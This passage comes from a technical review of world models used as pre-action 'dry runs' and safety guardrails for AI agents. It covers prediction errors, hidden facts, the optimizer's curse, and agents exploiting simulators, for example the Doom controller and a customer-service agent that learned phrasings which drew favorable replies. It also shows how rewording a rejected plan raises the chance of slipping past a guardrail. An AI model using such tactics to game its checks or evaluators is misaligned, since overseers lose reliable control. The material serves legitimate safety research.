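Yang and colleagues tested only plans that worked, so their experiment could measure how often a model wrongly rejected a plan but not how often it wrongly approved one. A model that approved every plan would have scored 100 percent. The researchers point out that convincing but flawed plans are difficult to write, because random sequences of actions are too obviously wrong.

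### Missing knowledge or accumulated error?

Before building R-WoM, the world model that looks up tutorials, Mei and colleagues compared short and long predictions. Besides the test of written plans described earlier, they had models pick the real next page from two options and decide which of two sequences of screens came from a successful attempt. The figures are percentages correct:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
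|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the next page | 77 | 81 | 86 |
| Writing a full procedure, no tutorial | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Writing a full procedure, with tutorial | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Recognizing progress | 84 | 86 | 87 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict the next state well but fail over longer horizons. Comparing the two tasks gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because guessing would score 50 percent on picking a page and close to zero on writing a procedure. The tests also had only 100 examples for picking pages and 40 for writing procedures. Tutorials helped a lot, which suggests that the main problem was missing knowledge about the software. They would have helped less if the errors had come mostly from the length of the procedure.

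Agents then planned one to four steps ahead. Without tutorials, success stopped improving after about two steps and then declined, while with R-WoM it peaked at about three. Tutorials may not account for the entire difference, because R-WoM also writes its whole rollout in one piece of reasoning, while WebDreamer alternates between predicting a page and proposing an action.

On tasks for which tutorials existed, these were the average success rates over three runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

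| Method | OSWorld, desktop (%) | WebArena, websites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Agent with tutorials | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| WebDreamer | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| R-WoM | 38.5 | 34.6 |

Tutorials helped on the desktop tasks only when combined with the world model, but on websites they accounted for most of the improvement by themselves. Where no tutorials existed, Mei and colleagues generated them from recorded sessions on other tasks, and R-WoM raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on OSWorld from 45.8 to 49.3 percent. The gains may not last as agents improve, since R-WoM's predictions gave almost no benefit to the stronger desktop agent that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026.

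### Keeping errors from building up

The simplest remedy is to predict only a short way ahead and replan after each real observation, as WebDreamer does, so that a wrong prediction does not carry over into the next. In Huang and colleagues' full WebShop rollouts, their original world model preserved only about a third of Qwen3-8B's successes. But when the agent used the same model to preview just the next page for each candidate action, its success rate rose from 14.5 to 24.0 percent.

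Replanning does not make individual predictions more accurate. With a 1 percent error rate, an agent that checks 30 actions one at a time still has a 26 percent chance of getting at least one wrong prediction. A wrong prediction matters most if the action is irreversible. A short horizon can also miss delayed harm. In the photo storage example, a rollout that ends when the plan changes will not reach the deletion a week later.

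Another remedy is to use real data where the model would otherwise have to invent it. The WebShop result suggests that the agent could search a shop or list a directory for real, since these actions change nothing important, and simulate only the purchase or the deletion. The model then doesn't have to predict the hardest steps. This works only if the real actions are harmless and the data is still current when the agent acts.

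A third approach is to predict the long-term effect directly, without writing out the steps in between. In the disk example, a rollout would simulate the deletion, the next nightly backup, and so on until someone needs an old file. With the direct approach, the model would be asked, "If this command runs, will anyone be able to restore last spring's records three months from now?" SafePred, a guardrail for computer-use agents, includes this kind of long-term prediction. This takes one prediction instead of dozens, so errors cannot pass from step to step. But that one prediction may be harder, and training a model to make it requires recordings that continue until the consequences appear. A reviewer also has no intermediate steps to check.

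## Which consequences can the model not see?

Shorter rollouts limit how far errors spread, but even a single step can have consequences the model cannot predict. Better training corrects some of these errors. For example, a model that has never encountered a company's billing tool can learn how the tool works from recordings. But if the outcome depends on a fact missing from everything the model receives, even the best possible model has to guess. The environment may hide the fact, or the software may have changed since training. The outcome may also depend on chance, on other people, or on a calculation the model cannot carry out.

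Let $h$ be the history the model receives, $a$ the proposed action and $y$ a possible outcome. The true probability of $y$ is

$$P(y \mid h, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(y \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is the probability of each state given the history, and the second is the probability of the outcome in that state. Training can bring a model's predictions closer to this distribution but cannot improve on it. A model that names only one outcome is therefore wrong at least this often:

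$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid h, a)$$

Suppose the off-site copies have stopped on 10 percent of servers with the same history as the one in the disk example. Even a perfectly trained model that predicts "the off-site copies remain" would be wrong about one in ten of these servers, and training it on more recordings of the same kind would not lower that error rate.

A model can also lose a fact that the history does contain. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact needed to choose a safe action. A model trained only to complete tasks may treat the two histories as the same. Better training can correct this error because the fact is in the history.

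### The Steam bug

In January 2015, users of Steam, Valve's platform for buying and playing games, discovered that its Linux version could delete all their files. The cause was one line in a script:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The command `rm -rf` deletes files and folders without asking for confirmation. The variable `STEAMROOT` should contain the location of Steam's folder, and the asterisk stands for everything inside it. If the variable was empty, the command applied to the system's top-level folder, as bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) explained. File permissions protected the operating system but not the user's own files. One user also lost the contents of a 3-terabyte external backup drive, although most of the important files were in the cloud too.

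*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, explains how the variable could be empty. An earlier line took the path used to start the script, removed the last slash and everything after it, entered the remaining folder and stored its location. If the path had no slash, the line removed nothing, so the script tried to enter a folder with its own file name. That failed, and the script stored an empty value.

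| How the script starts | Value of `STEAMROOT` | What the command deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `/opt/steam/update.sh` | `/opt/steam` | The contents of Steam's folder |
| `update.sh`, from inside that folder | Empty | Every file the user is allowed to delete |

The text of the delete command is identical in both cases, so a model that receives only that text and makes a single prediction will be wrong about one of them. It would probably predict that the command clears Steam's folder, since that is the line's purpose and usual result. Training on more recordings of successful clean-ups would only make the model more confident in that prediction.

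More context can solve the problem. A capable model could work out from the whole script that the variable might be empty. If it also had the path used to start the script, it could work out whether it was. Valve had the script but not the users' computers. The company told GamesBeat that a handful of users had reported the bug after moving their Steam installation by hand, and that it had not been able to reproduce the bug.

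A model can make errors even when the text contains all the necessary information. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows two attempted repairs of the Steam script that differ by one character. One allows the deletion only if the folder is not the top-level folder, and the other only if it is. A model can learn to tell the two repairs apart.

By contrast, one of the study tasks in *ShellVis* (2026) depends on a separate file. A code assistant has written a script that deletes the folder of each user on a list. The list contains a stray blank line, which makes the script delete the folder that holds all the users' folders. The blank line is not visible in the script, but anyone who opened the list could find it.

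A model that lacks a fact can still make a conditional prediction, such as "this deletes Steam's files, or all the user's files if `STEAMROOT` is empty". Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues built SaSh, a program that analyzes scripts in a similar way. It uses symbols to represent all the values a variable could have, follows both branches where a command might succeed or fail, and checks whether any branch could delete an important folder. It found the bug in the full 450-line Steam script in 4.8 seconds. Across 61 faulty programs, it found 115 of 116 known bugs and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions.

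SaSh does not check every possibility, because almost any script can do damage in some environment. For example, someone could start the Steam script in a way that sets the variable to `/home`, the folder that contains users' files. Warning about every such case would mean warning about most delete commands. SaSh therefore assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles failure. A dry run that lists conditions has the same problem, because shortening the list to avoid false alarms may remove the condition that matters.

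### Side effects in company software

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict side effects that spread through linked records. The study ran on a test version of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support requests, equipment and user accounts. This version contained 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which change records automatically when certain conditions are met.

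In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. If the employee now has more than three items, a workflow lowers the employee's security clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded.

In 67 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, the models received one to five actions and had to list every resulting change to the database, including the table, the column and the old and new values. Gupta and colleagues scored the overlap between the predicted and actual changes:

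$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{actual}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{actual}|}$$

If a model lists four changes, three of them correct, and twelve changes actually occurred, the overlap is 3/13, or 23 percent. The three models did about as well as that on average:

| Model | Average overlap (%) | Complete list exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 8.6 |
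| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes. Gemini 3 Pro listed about the right number, but many were wrong. The scoring was strict enough to count writing "0" instead of "False" as an error, but it excluded changes to background system tables, which can number in the hundreds for a single action.

In another 50 tasks, agents had to carry out about 13 steps without breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on who may receive certain equipment. They worked either with the software's ordinary replies or with an audit log that also listed the database changes after each action. The figures are percentages of tasks:

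| Model | Completed, replies only | Completed with no rule broken, replies only | Completed, with log | Completed with no rule broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

The log helped every model, but even the best agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks without breaking a rule. Gupta and colleagues found that agents lost track of records that changed several times. Agents also see the log only after they act, so it can reveal damage but not prevent it. The researchers suggest that agents predict the log before acting and learn from the differences between the predicted and actual logs.

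Training could remove many of these errors, because the workflows follow fixed rules. The models did poorly partly because they had no access to those rules. Newer, more capable models would not learn one company's private rules from general training either. Even a model with all the rules would need the current state of the records. To predict whether an assignment will lower someone's clearance, it needs to know how many items that person already has, which it could look up if it had read access.

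### Does causal structure help?

If a model has the necessary facts, it still has to trace their indirect effects. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested whether a forward model, another term for a world model, does this better when it explicitly represents causes. The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 numerical variables, with no text or real software. In the causal model, each variable has its own small network $f_i$, which uses only the variables that directly affect it:

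$$z^i_{t+1} = f_i(\text{direct causes of } z^i \text{ at step } t) + \epsilon^i_t$$

Here $z^i$ is the variable and $\epsilon^i_t$ is random noise. The model learns from data which variables affect which others. An action sets one or more variables to chosen values, and in later steps the effects spread to the variables that depend on them.

A planner used the model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected any action that would push a "safety variable" past a limit, and did nothing if no action remained. The actions affected the safety variable indirectly, so the model had to trace their effects through other variables. A score of 0 means the planner was as safe as one with the true equations, and 1 means it was as unsafe as one that assumed actions had no effect:

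| Forward model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal links between observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal links | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal links between learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Causal structure helped most in the larger systems and for actions that set two variables at once, a kind of action that never occurred in training. The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 was within the noise. The models without causal links also improved considerably when Madapathi built in the direct effect of each action, so that they only had to predict what followed. The second row shows these improved versions.

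The same structure made predictions worse when the model had to learn its own internal variables. For example, an action on the third observed variable changed the third internal variable, but training did not ensure that the two corresponded. Madapathi recommends building forward models around the variables that the actions and safety rules refer to, such as the fields of a database.

In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Madapathi later reran the experiments and withdrew the claim. The original causal model had learned no causal links, so its predictions depended only on the action. The test could not reveal this because every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The unsafe actions also used values outside the training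 range. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 percent.

The new results are more reliable but come from favorable conditions. The models could observe every variable with only a little noise, and they learned from 10,000 steps, about half of which included a random intervention. A company would not let an agent delete its databases at random to collect training data. The experiments show how structure can reduce errors that a model can learn to avoid, but not whether structure helps when part of the state is hidden.

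### When the software changes

A model can also be wrong because its training data is out of date. Suppose a storage provider changes its delete command so that files no longer go to a trash folder. A model trained on recordings from before the change will still predict that the files can be restored, and adding more of those recordings will not help. Recordings made after the change will help, but someone may already have lost files by then.

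*Experience Rot* (2026) tested a similar problem in agents. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail of the interface. In the to-do list app Todoist, for example, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others. An agent completed a task on one version and later worked on either the same version or the other one, with no notice of the change. The success rate of agents with out-of-date experience fell to 23 percent, far below that of agents with no experience. The experiment did not test world models, but a model that relies on old recordings could make the same mistake.

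### One action, several outcomes

Even a model with the complete current state cannot always predict a single outcome. A network connection may fail during an upload, or a colleague may save new work in a folder between the dry run and the deletion. Li and colleagues, who built the world model with read access to real systems, describe a similar conflict when an agent tries several plans at the same time in one live system. If one plan deletes a resource, the others can no longer access it.

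In these cases, a prediction of the most likely outcome can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a database migration has a 90 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of destroying the records. A model that always predicts success is right nine times out of ten but never warns of the loss. If the benefit is $B$, the cost of the loss is $L$ and its probability is $p$, the migration is worthwhile on average only if

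$$(1-p)B > pL$$

At $p = 0.1$, the benefit has to be more than a ninth of the harm from the loss. Predicting only success is equivalent to setting $p$ to zero. Averaging the outcomes doesn't work for text either, because no useful description lies halfway between "the records are intact" and "the records are gone".

One remedy is to sample many predictions. If the model gives an outcome probability $q$, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent samples is

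$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

An outcome with a probability of 1 percent has only an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples, and about a 95 percent chance in 300. Asking the model to list possible failures may reveal the outcome sooner, but does not show how likely it is.

Sampling shows the model's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. If the model gives a failure a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the real probability is 1 in 100, a set of 300 samples will contain no failure 97 percent of the time. Sampling also cannot reveal hidden facts. If half the predictions include working off-site backups, that is a good reason to check, but it does not show whether this server has them.

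### Other people's reactions

People's responses depend partly on chance and on facts hidden from the model. A supplier's response to an agent's complaint may depend on the reader's mood, an earlier dispute or a rival offer that the agent has no record of. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a system that learned to simulate users from 384,000 human conversations. Such data can teach a model what people usually write, but it does not include a particular supplier's private reasons.

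The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) partly allows for this uncertainty. When it predicts what a customer will write next, it generates several plausible replies in its reasoning, then outputs one. One reply is enough to continue a practice conversation, but the discarded replies may matter more for a safety check, because one of them could be the customer canceling a contract, which a guardrail that receives only the final prediction would miss.

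### Programs that have to run

Some outcomes are difficult to predict even when the model has every relevant fact and chance plays no part. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H's answer is that D stops, and stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

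The same limit applies to harmful actions. If a delete command comes at the end of an arbitrary program, predicting whether the file will be deleted requires predicting whether the program ever reaches that command. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result, Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they do.

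These theorems rule out a method that is always right, but a model can still be right about most programs. Sultan and colleagues tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying programs that always stop and 0.97 at identifying those that can run forever. It did worse on longer programs, and its errors were concentrated in programs that run several tasks at once. When it correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41 percent of the time, so a guardrail could not verify most of these answers.

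Recordings of past runs cannot fully solve this problem. *CWM* (2025) notes that no finite recording can show that a program runs forever. A dry run usually needs to cover only a limited period, for example to find out whether a script will delete anything in the next hour. Running the script for an hour in an isolated copy of the system would show this, but a model may have to do much of the same calculation to predict it. Suppose a script computes a cryptographic checksum of a large archive and deletes the archive if the result does not match a stored value. A model can easily predict what the script will do in either case, but there is no known shortcut for finding out whether the checksum will match.

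## What goes wrong when an agent searches for plans the model approves?

Hidden facts, chance and out-of-date data make some predictions wrong. An agent that compares many plans runs into these errors more often than one that tests a single action, because plans with overly favorable predictions are more likely to rank first. Researchers call this model exploitation. An agent can do it just by choosing the plan with the best prediction, without any intent to deceive.

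### Why the winner is often misjudged

Let $U(x)$ be the real value of a plan $x$ and $\varepsilon_x$ the model's error about it. The agent has only the predicted value,

$$\hat U(x) = U(x) + \varepsilon_x$$

and it picks the plan with the highest one. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that repeatedly edit a program or prompt and keep the version that scores best. The winner tends to be the candidate with the most favorable error, an effect that Smith and Winkler described in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

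In the simplest case, every plan is really worth 0 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution. Any one plan then has a 2.3 percent chance of an error above 2, but the chance of at least one such error among 100 plans is 90 percent. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth about 1.5, and the best-looking of 100 about 2.5.

Real plans differ in value, which makes the result less bleak. The last two columns below assume that real values vary as much as the errors do:

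| Plans compared | Predicted value of the winner if all plans are worth 0 | Predicted value if plans differ | Real value if plans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

More search still finds better plans here, but half of the winner's predicted value is error.

Averages are less reassuring for irreversible actions, because a single error can outweigh everything else. The agent in the disk example might have 100 ways to free space. Suppose ten of them delete the only copy of some data, and these free more space than any of the others. The model detects such a loss 90 percent of the time. If the agent picked a plan at random, the chance of picking a harmful plan that the model had missed would be 1 percent. But the agent picks the approved plan that frees the most space, which is a harmful one whenever the model misses at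 least one of the ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

Few dry runs involve this much search. WebDreamer, for example, compares only a handful of actions at each step. But an agent can also search by revising and resubmitting a plan each time a guardrail rejects it. If each reworded version of a harmful plan has an independent 1 percent chance of approval, an agent that submits up to 100 versions has a 63 percent chance of getting one approved. The real chance would probably be lower, because the model would tend to judge similar versions alike.

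An adversary could also deliberately choose inputs that mislead the model. *False Prophets* (2026) recommends training textual world models on such attacks to make the models more robust.

### Would a more accurate model prevent it?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total it collects in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

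$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

If the agent can continuously adjust the probabilities of its actions, essentially every imperfect model provably ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The exceptions are models that still rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy earns the same reward. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent these errors.

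The theorem does not show that the misranking is large or that an agent will find it. The researchers therefore also calculated how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the model's largest one-step error in total variation distance, this safe horizon is

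$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the safe horizon is 3.7 steps. Extending it to ten steps requires a $\delta$ of about 0.001. If the model is completely wrong about even one action, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1.1 steps, which covers little more than the immediate reward. A textual model that predicts a single outcome is often either right or completely wrong, so the result supports using short rollouts but rarely guarantees that one is safe.

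### The Doom experiment

In a well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to play Doom inside a learned model of the game. An evolutionary algorithm selected the versions of this 1,088-parameter controller that survived longest in the model. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. It could also move in a way that made fireballs disappear as they started to form, but neither trick worked in the real game.

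Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The controller had access to the dream network's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the game engine. The controller also tended to reach situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were wrong.

They could make the dream more or less random with a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the network almost always produces its most likely prediction, while at a high temperature the fireballs move less predictably. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 runs of the real game, which last at most 2,100 time steps:

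| Temperature | Average survival in the dream | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest-temperature dreams did slightly worse than random, despite almost perfect scores in training. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller needed no trick to prevent fireballs, because the network was stuck on the outcome in which none appears, and the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. A textual model that always predicts a successful database migration makes the same kind of error.

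Adding more noise to the model's simulated game made its flaws harder to exploit, and the best controller was trained in a simulation that was harder than the real game. At a noise setting of 1.30, the simulation was too difficult for the controller to learn much. That controller survived for less time on average than the best one, but it played more safely and its results varied much less from run to run.

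Newer world models have the same problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into the robot's grasp in the learned model. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the model on the results. A failed grasp does no harm, but the same repair for a delete command would require carrying out the deletion. *RENEW* (2026) describes a way to repair exploited models using preferences, which could suit irreversible actions better if people can compare predicted outcomes without anyone taking the actions.

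### A simulated customer

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect in text. The researchers trained a customer service agent that worked on a functioning database, while another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The agent learned faster and earned higher rewards with the more predictable customer, the one at 0.1.

The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The retail score of the agent trained with the low-temperature customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its scores stayed high with the original simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only with that simulator would not have revealed the drop. The agent trained with the more varied customer eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

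According to the researchers, the first agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from its training partner. The scores fit this explanation, but GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment does not show how either agent would do with people.

### Which remedies have reached textual models?

Short rollouts are the simplest defense in model-based reinforcement learning, because a search that covers fewer predicted steps has fewer chances to reach a state that the model misjudges. Developers can also train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

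$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the model's uncertainty about the action, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains that MOReL, a 2020 method, goes further by turning highly uncertain transitions into dead ends.

Using several models would help a lot in the disk example if their errors were independent. Three models would all miss the loss in only 1 of 1,000 harmful plans. If the agent dropped every plan that any of them flagged, its chance of choosing a harmful one would fall from 65 percent to about 1 percent. The agent would also drop more harmless plans, since any one model could block them.

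Textual systems mostly rely on short rollouts. WebDreamer works best when it simulates one step ahead, and R-WoM works best at about three steps. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) has the agent use a forecast only if it passes a threshold, but this filter is only as reliable as the uncertainty measure it uses. *LOGIGEN* makes its simulated customer more varied, which is the textual equivalent of adding noise to the dream environment.

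Checking whether separately trained models agree is less common. WebDreamer, WMA, WAC and R-WoM each use a single world model. WebDreamer averages several simulations of an action, but this only evens out random differences between samples. If the model wrongly predicts that a deleted folder goes to the trash, most or all of the samples will contain the same mistake.

### Agents trained inside textual simulators

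If textual models were as easy to exploit as the calm Doom dreams, agents trained in them would fail on real software. Two systems from 2025, DreamGym and Simia, provide a test of this.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which is built around a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that simulates the environment. For each action, the model looks up similar past experiences, reasons in writing and predicts the next state. It also decides whether the agent completed the task and writes harder variations of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

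They tested the trained agents in the original environments. These are average success rates for three small language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method:

| Training | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the real environment | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| DreamGym only | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

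Agents trained in DreamGym did about as well on WebShop as agents trained only in the real environment, and 5.5 points worse on ALFWorld. After a short period of real training, the DreamGym agents did better than the others. The WebArena-Lite result is weaker evidence for DreamGym because real training went badly there. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, some sessions failed, and the benchmark graded some tasks wrongly. DreamGym also needed real recordings to build its simulator, including 3,600 sessions from WebShop.

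Chen and colleagues also worked out when progress in a simulator must carry over to reality. If $\Delta$ is the most by which the model can misjudge any policy's total reward, then

$$\text{real gain} \ge \text{simulated gain} - 2\Delta$$

The error bound $\Delta$ counts twice because the model may underestimate the old policy's total reward and overestimate the new one's. With an error of 1 percent per step and an effective horizon of ten steps, the simulation lemma gives $\Delta = 0.9$. The simulated gain must then exceed 1.8, out of a maximum total reward of 10, to guarantee any real gain. The agents did much better than this kind of worst-case guarantee would suggest.

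Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used a simulator with no special training. In their system, Simia, the general-purpose model o4-mini received descriptions of the tools, the expected reply format and a sample session. It then played the software and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, practised on OfficeBench tasks that involve one office application, and the team tested it on tasks with two or three:

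| Training | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The simulator's lead over the real environment is small. Judging by the percentages, the difference on the two-application tasks would be two tasks out of 51. The researchers attribute the lead to better error messages. The real software returned short, fixed messages, while the simulator's messages gave reasons, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. These reasons helped the agent learn, but in a dry run they would be wrong predictions, because the real software doesn't give them.

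Neither system shows a collapse like the one in Doom, where survival fell from 2,086 steps in the dream to 193 in the game. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that an agent trained in a textual simulator will mostly learn the simulator's mistakes. But the agents had some advantages over the Doom controller. They started as language models with broadly sensible behavior, and DreamGym's training method discouraged large changes in that behavior. Simia's reinforcement learning also lasted only 64 steps, while the agent in *LOGIGEN* did not decline until after step 600. The set-ups are too different to compare directly, but longer training might have exposed more exploitation.

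Textual simulators can also mislead an agent during training. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists invented facts, contradictions and unnoticed drift in the simulated state, all of which can corrupt the agent's rewards.

Task success is limited evidence that a simulator is good enough for safety checks. An agent that buys the right product but also changes a privacy setting can get the same score as one that only buys the product. Training also uses thousands of predictions, so a few bad ones may have little effect on what the agent learns, whereas a dry run may depend on a single prediction about a live system. A simulator that never predicted a permanent loss could still train a good shopping agent, but it would be useless for checking deletions.

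### When the agent and the model share a mistake

In one version of WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them, so a false belief can affect every stage. For example, a model might wrongly believe that a cloud provider keeps deleted backups for thirty days. It would propose deleting a backup because that seems safe, and then predict for the same reason that the owner could still restore it.

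When a world model shares an agent's false assumptions, its average accuracy overstates how well it screens out the agent's harmful actions. An agent mostly proposes actions that it expects to go well, so its harmful proposals are often based on a false assumption. A world model that makes the same assumption will approve those proposals, even if it predicts the results of most other actions correctly.

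The size of the problem depends on how closely the errors match. Suppose the agent and the world model each misjudge a share $p$ of harmful actions, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. They both misjudge the same action with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, the agent and the dry run miss the same harmful action 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent and 5.5 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, this rises to 10 percent, so the dry run catches none of the harmful actions that the agent misjudged.

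A second query to the same model can still catch an oversight, but it is unlikely to correct a false belief. For example, an agent trying to free disk space may overlook a consequence that it would mention if asked what the command would destroy.

Wang and colleagues warn that parts of a system can fail together when they share data and internal representations, and that a model is useful for evaluating another system only if the two are sufficiently independent. For example, the agent's weakness with the simulated customer appeared only when a different language model played the customer. A simulator's errors can also feed back into it. DreamGym stores its own simulated sessions and later retrieves them as examples, so an invented detail could later serve as evidence.

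Using a different language model for the dry run reduces the overlap in errors, although models trained on similar public text may still share some. A different model also cannot supply a fact missing from the transcript, such as the failure of the off-site backups.

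## Do dry runs stop harmful actions?

In benchmark tests, agents usually break fewer safety rules when a guardrail predicts the effects of their actions. But simpler checks that don't write out a prediction achieve much of the same improvement. Predictive guardrails also block some harmless work, and in some tests they block a fifth of it or more.

### Predicting an effect and judging it

A safety check must predict what an action would do and judge whether that is acceptable. In the disk example, the prediction is that the server would lose its only copies of old data. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the administrator's wishes and the company's rules about keeping records, and even a perfect model of the server would include neither. The check catches a harmful action only if both steps succeed, so their success rates multiply. If the world model includes the loss in 90 percent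 of its predictions, and the judge flags 90 percent of those predictions, the check catches 81 percent of such deletions.

A reviewer can understand an action's effect and still make the wrong decision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language model approves or blocks risky commands in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, this model had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

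Training a model to predict better does not necessarily make it a better judge. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, compared three versions of the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each version answered yes-or-no questions about the next screen on a phone, then labeled 204 recorded phone sessions as safe or risky. The last column follows from the precision and recall in their results:

| Version | Questions about the next screen right (%) | Risky sessions flagged (%) | Safe sessions flagged (%) |
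|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 70.2 | 64 | 27 |
| Trained to predict screens | 71.4 | 51 | 21 |
| Trained to predict screens and judge risk | 76.2 | 79 | 40 |

The version trained only to predict screens flagged fewer risky sessions than the original model. Training on both tasks increased the number of risky sessions flagged, but also the number of false alarms.

### Judging the action as it looks now

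Many guardrails judge an action without first writing a prediction of its effects. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a typical one. A language model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the model blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same screen.

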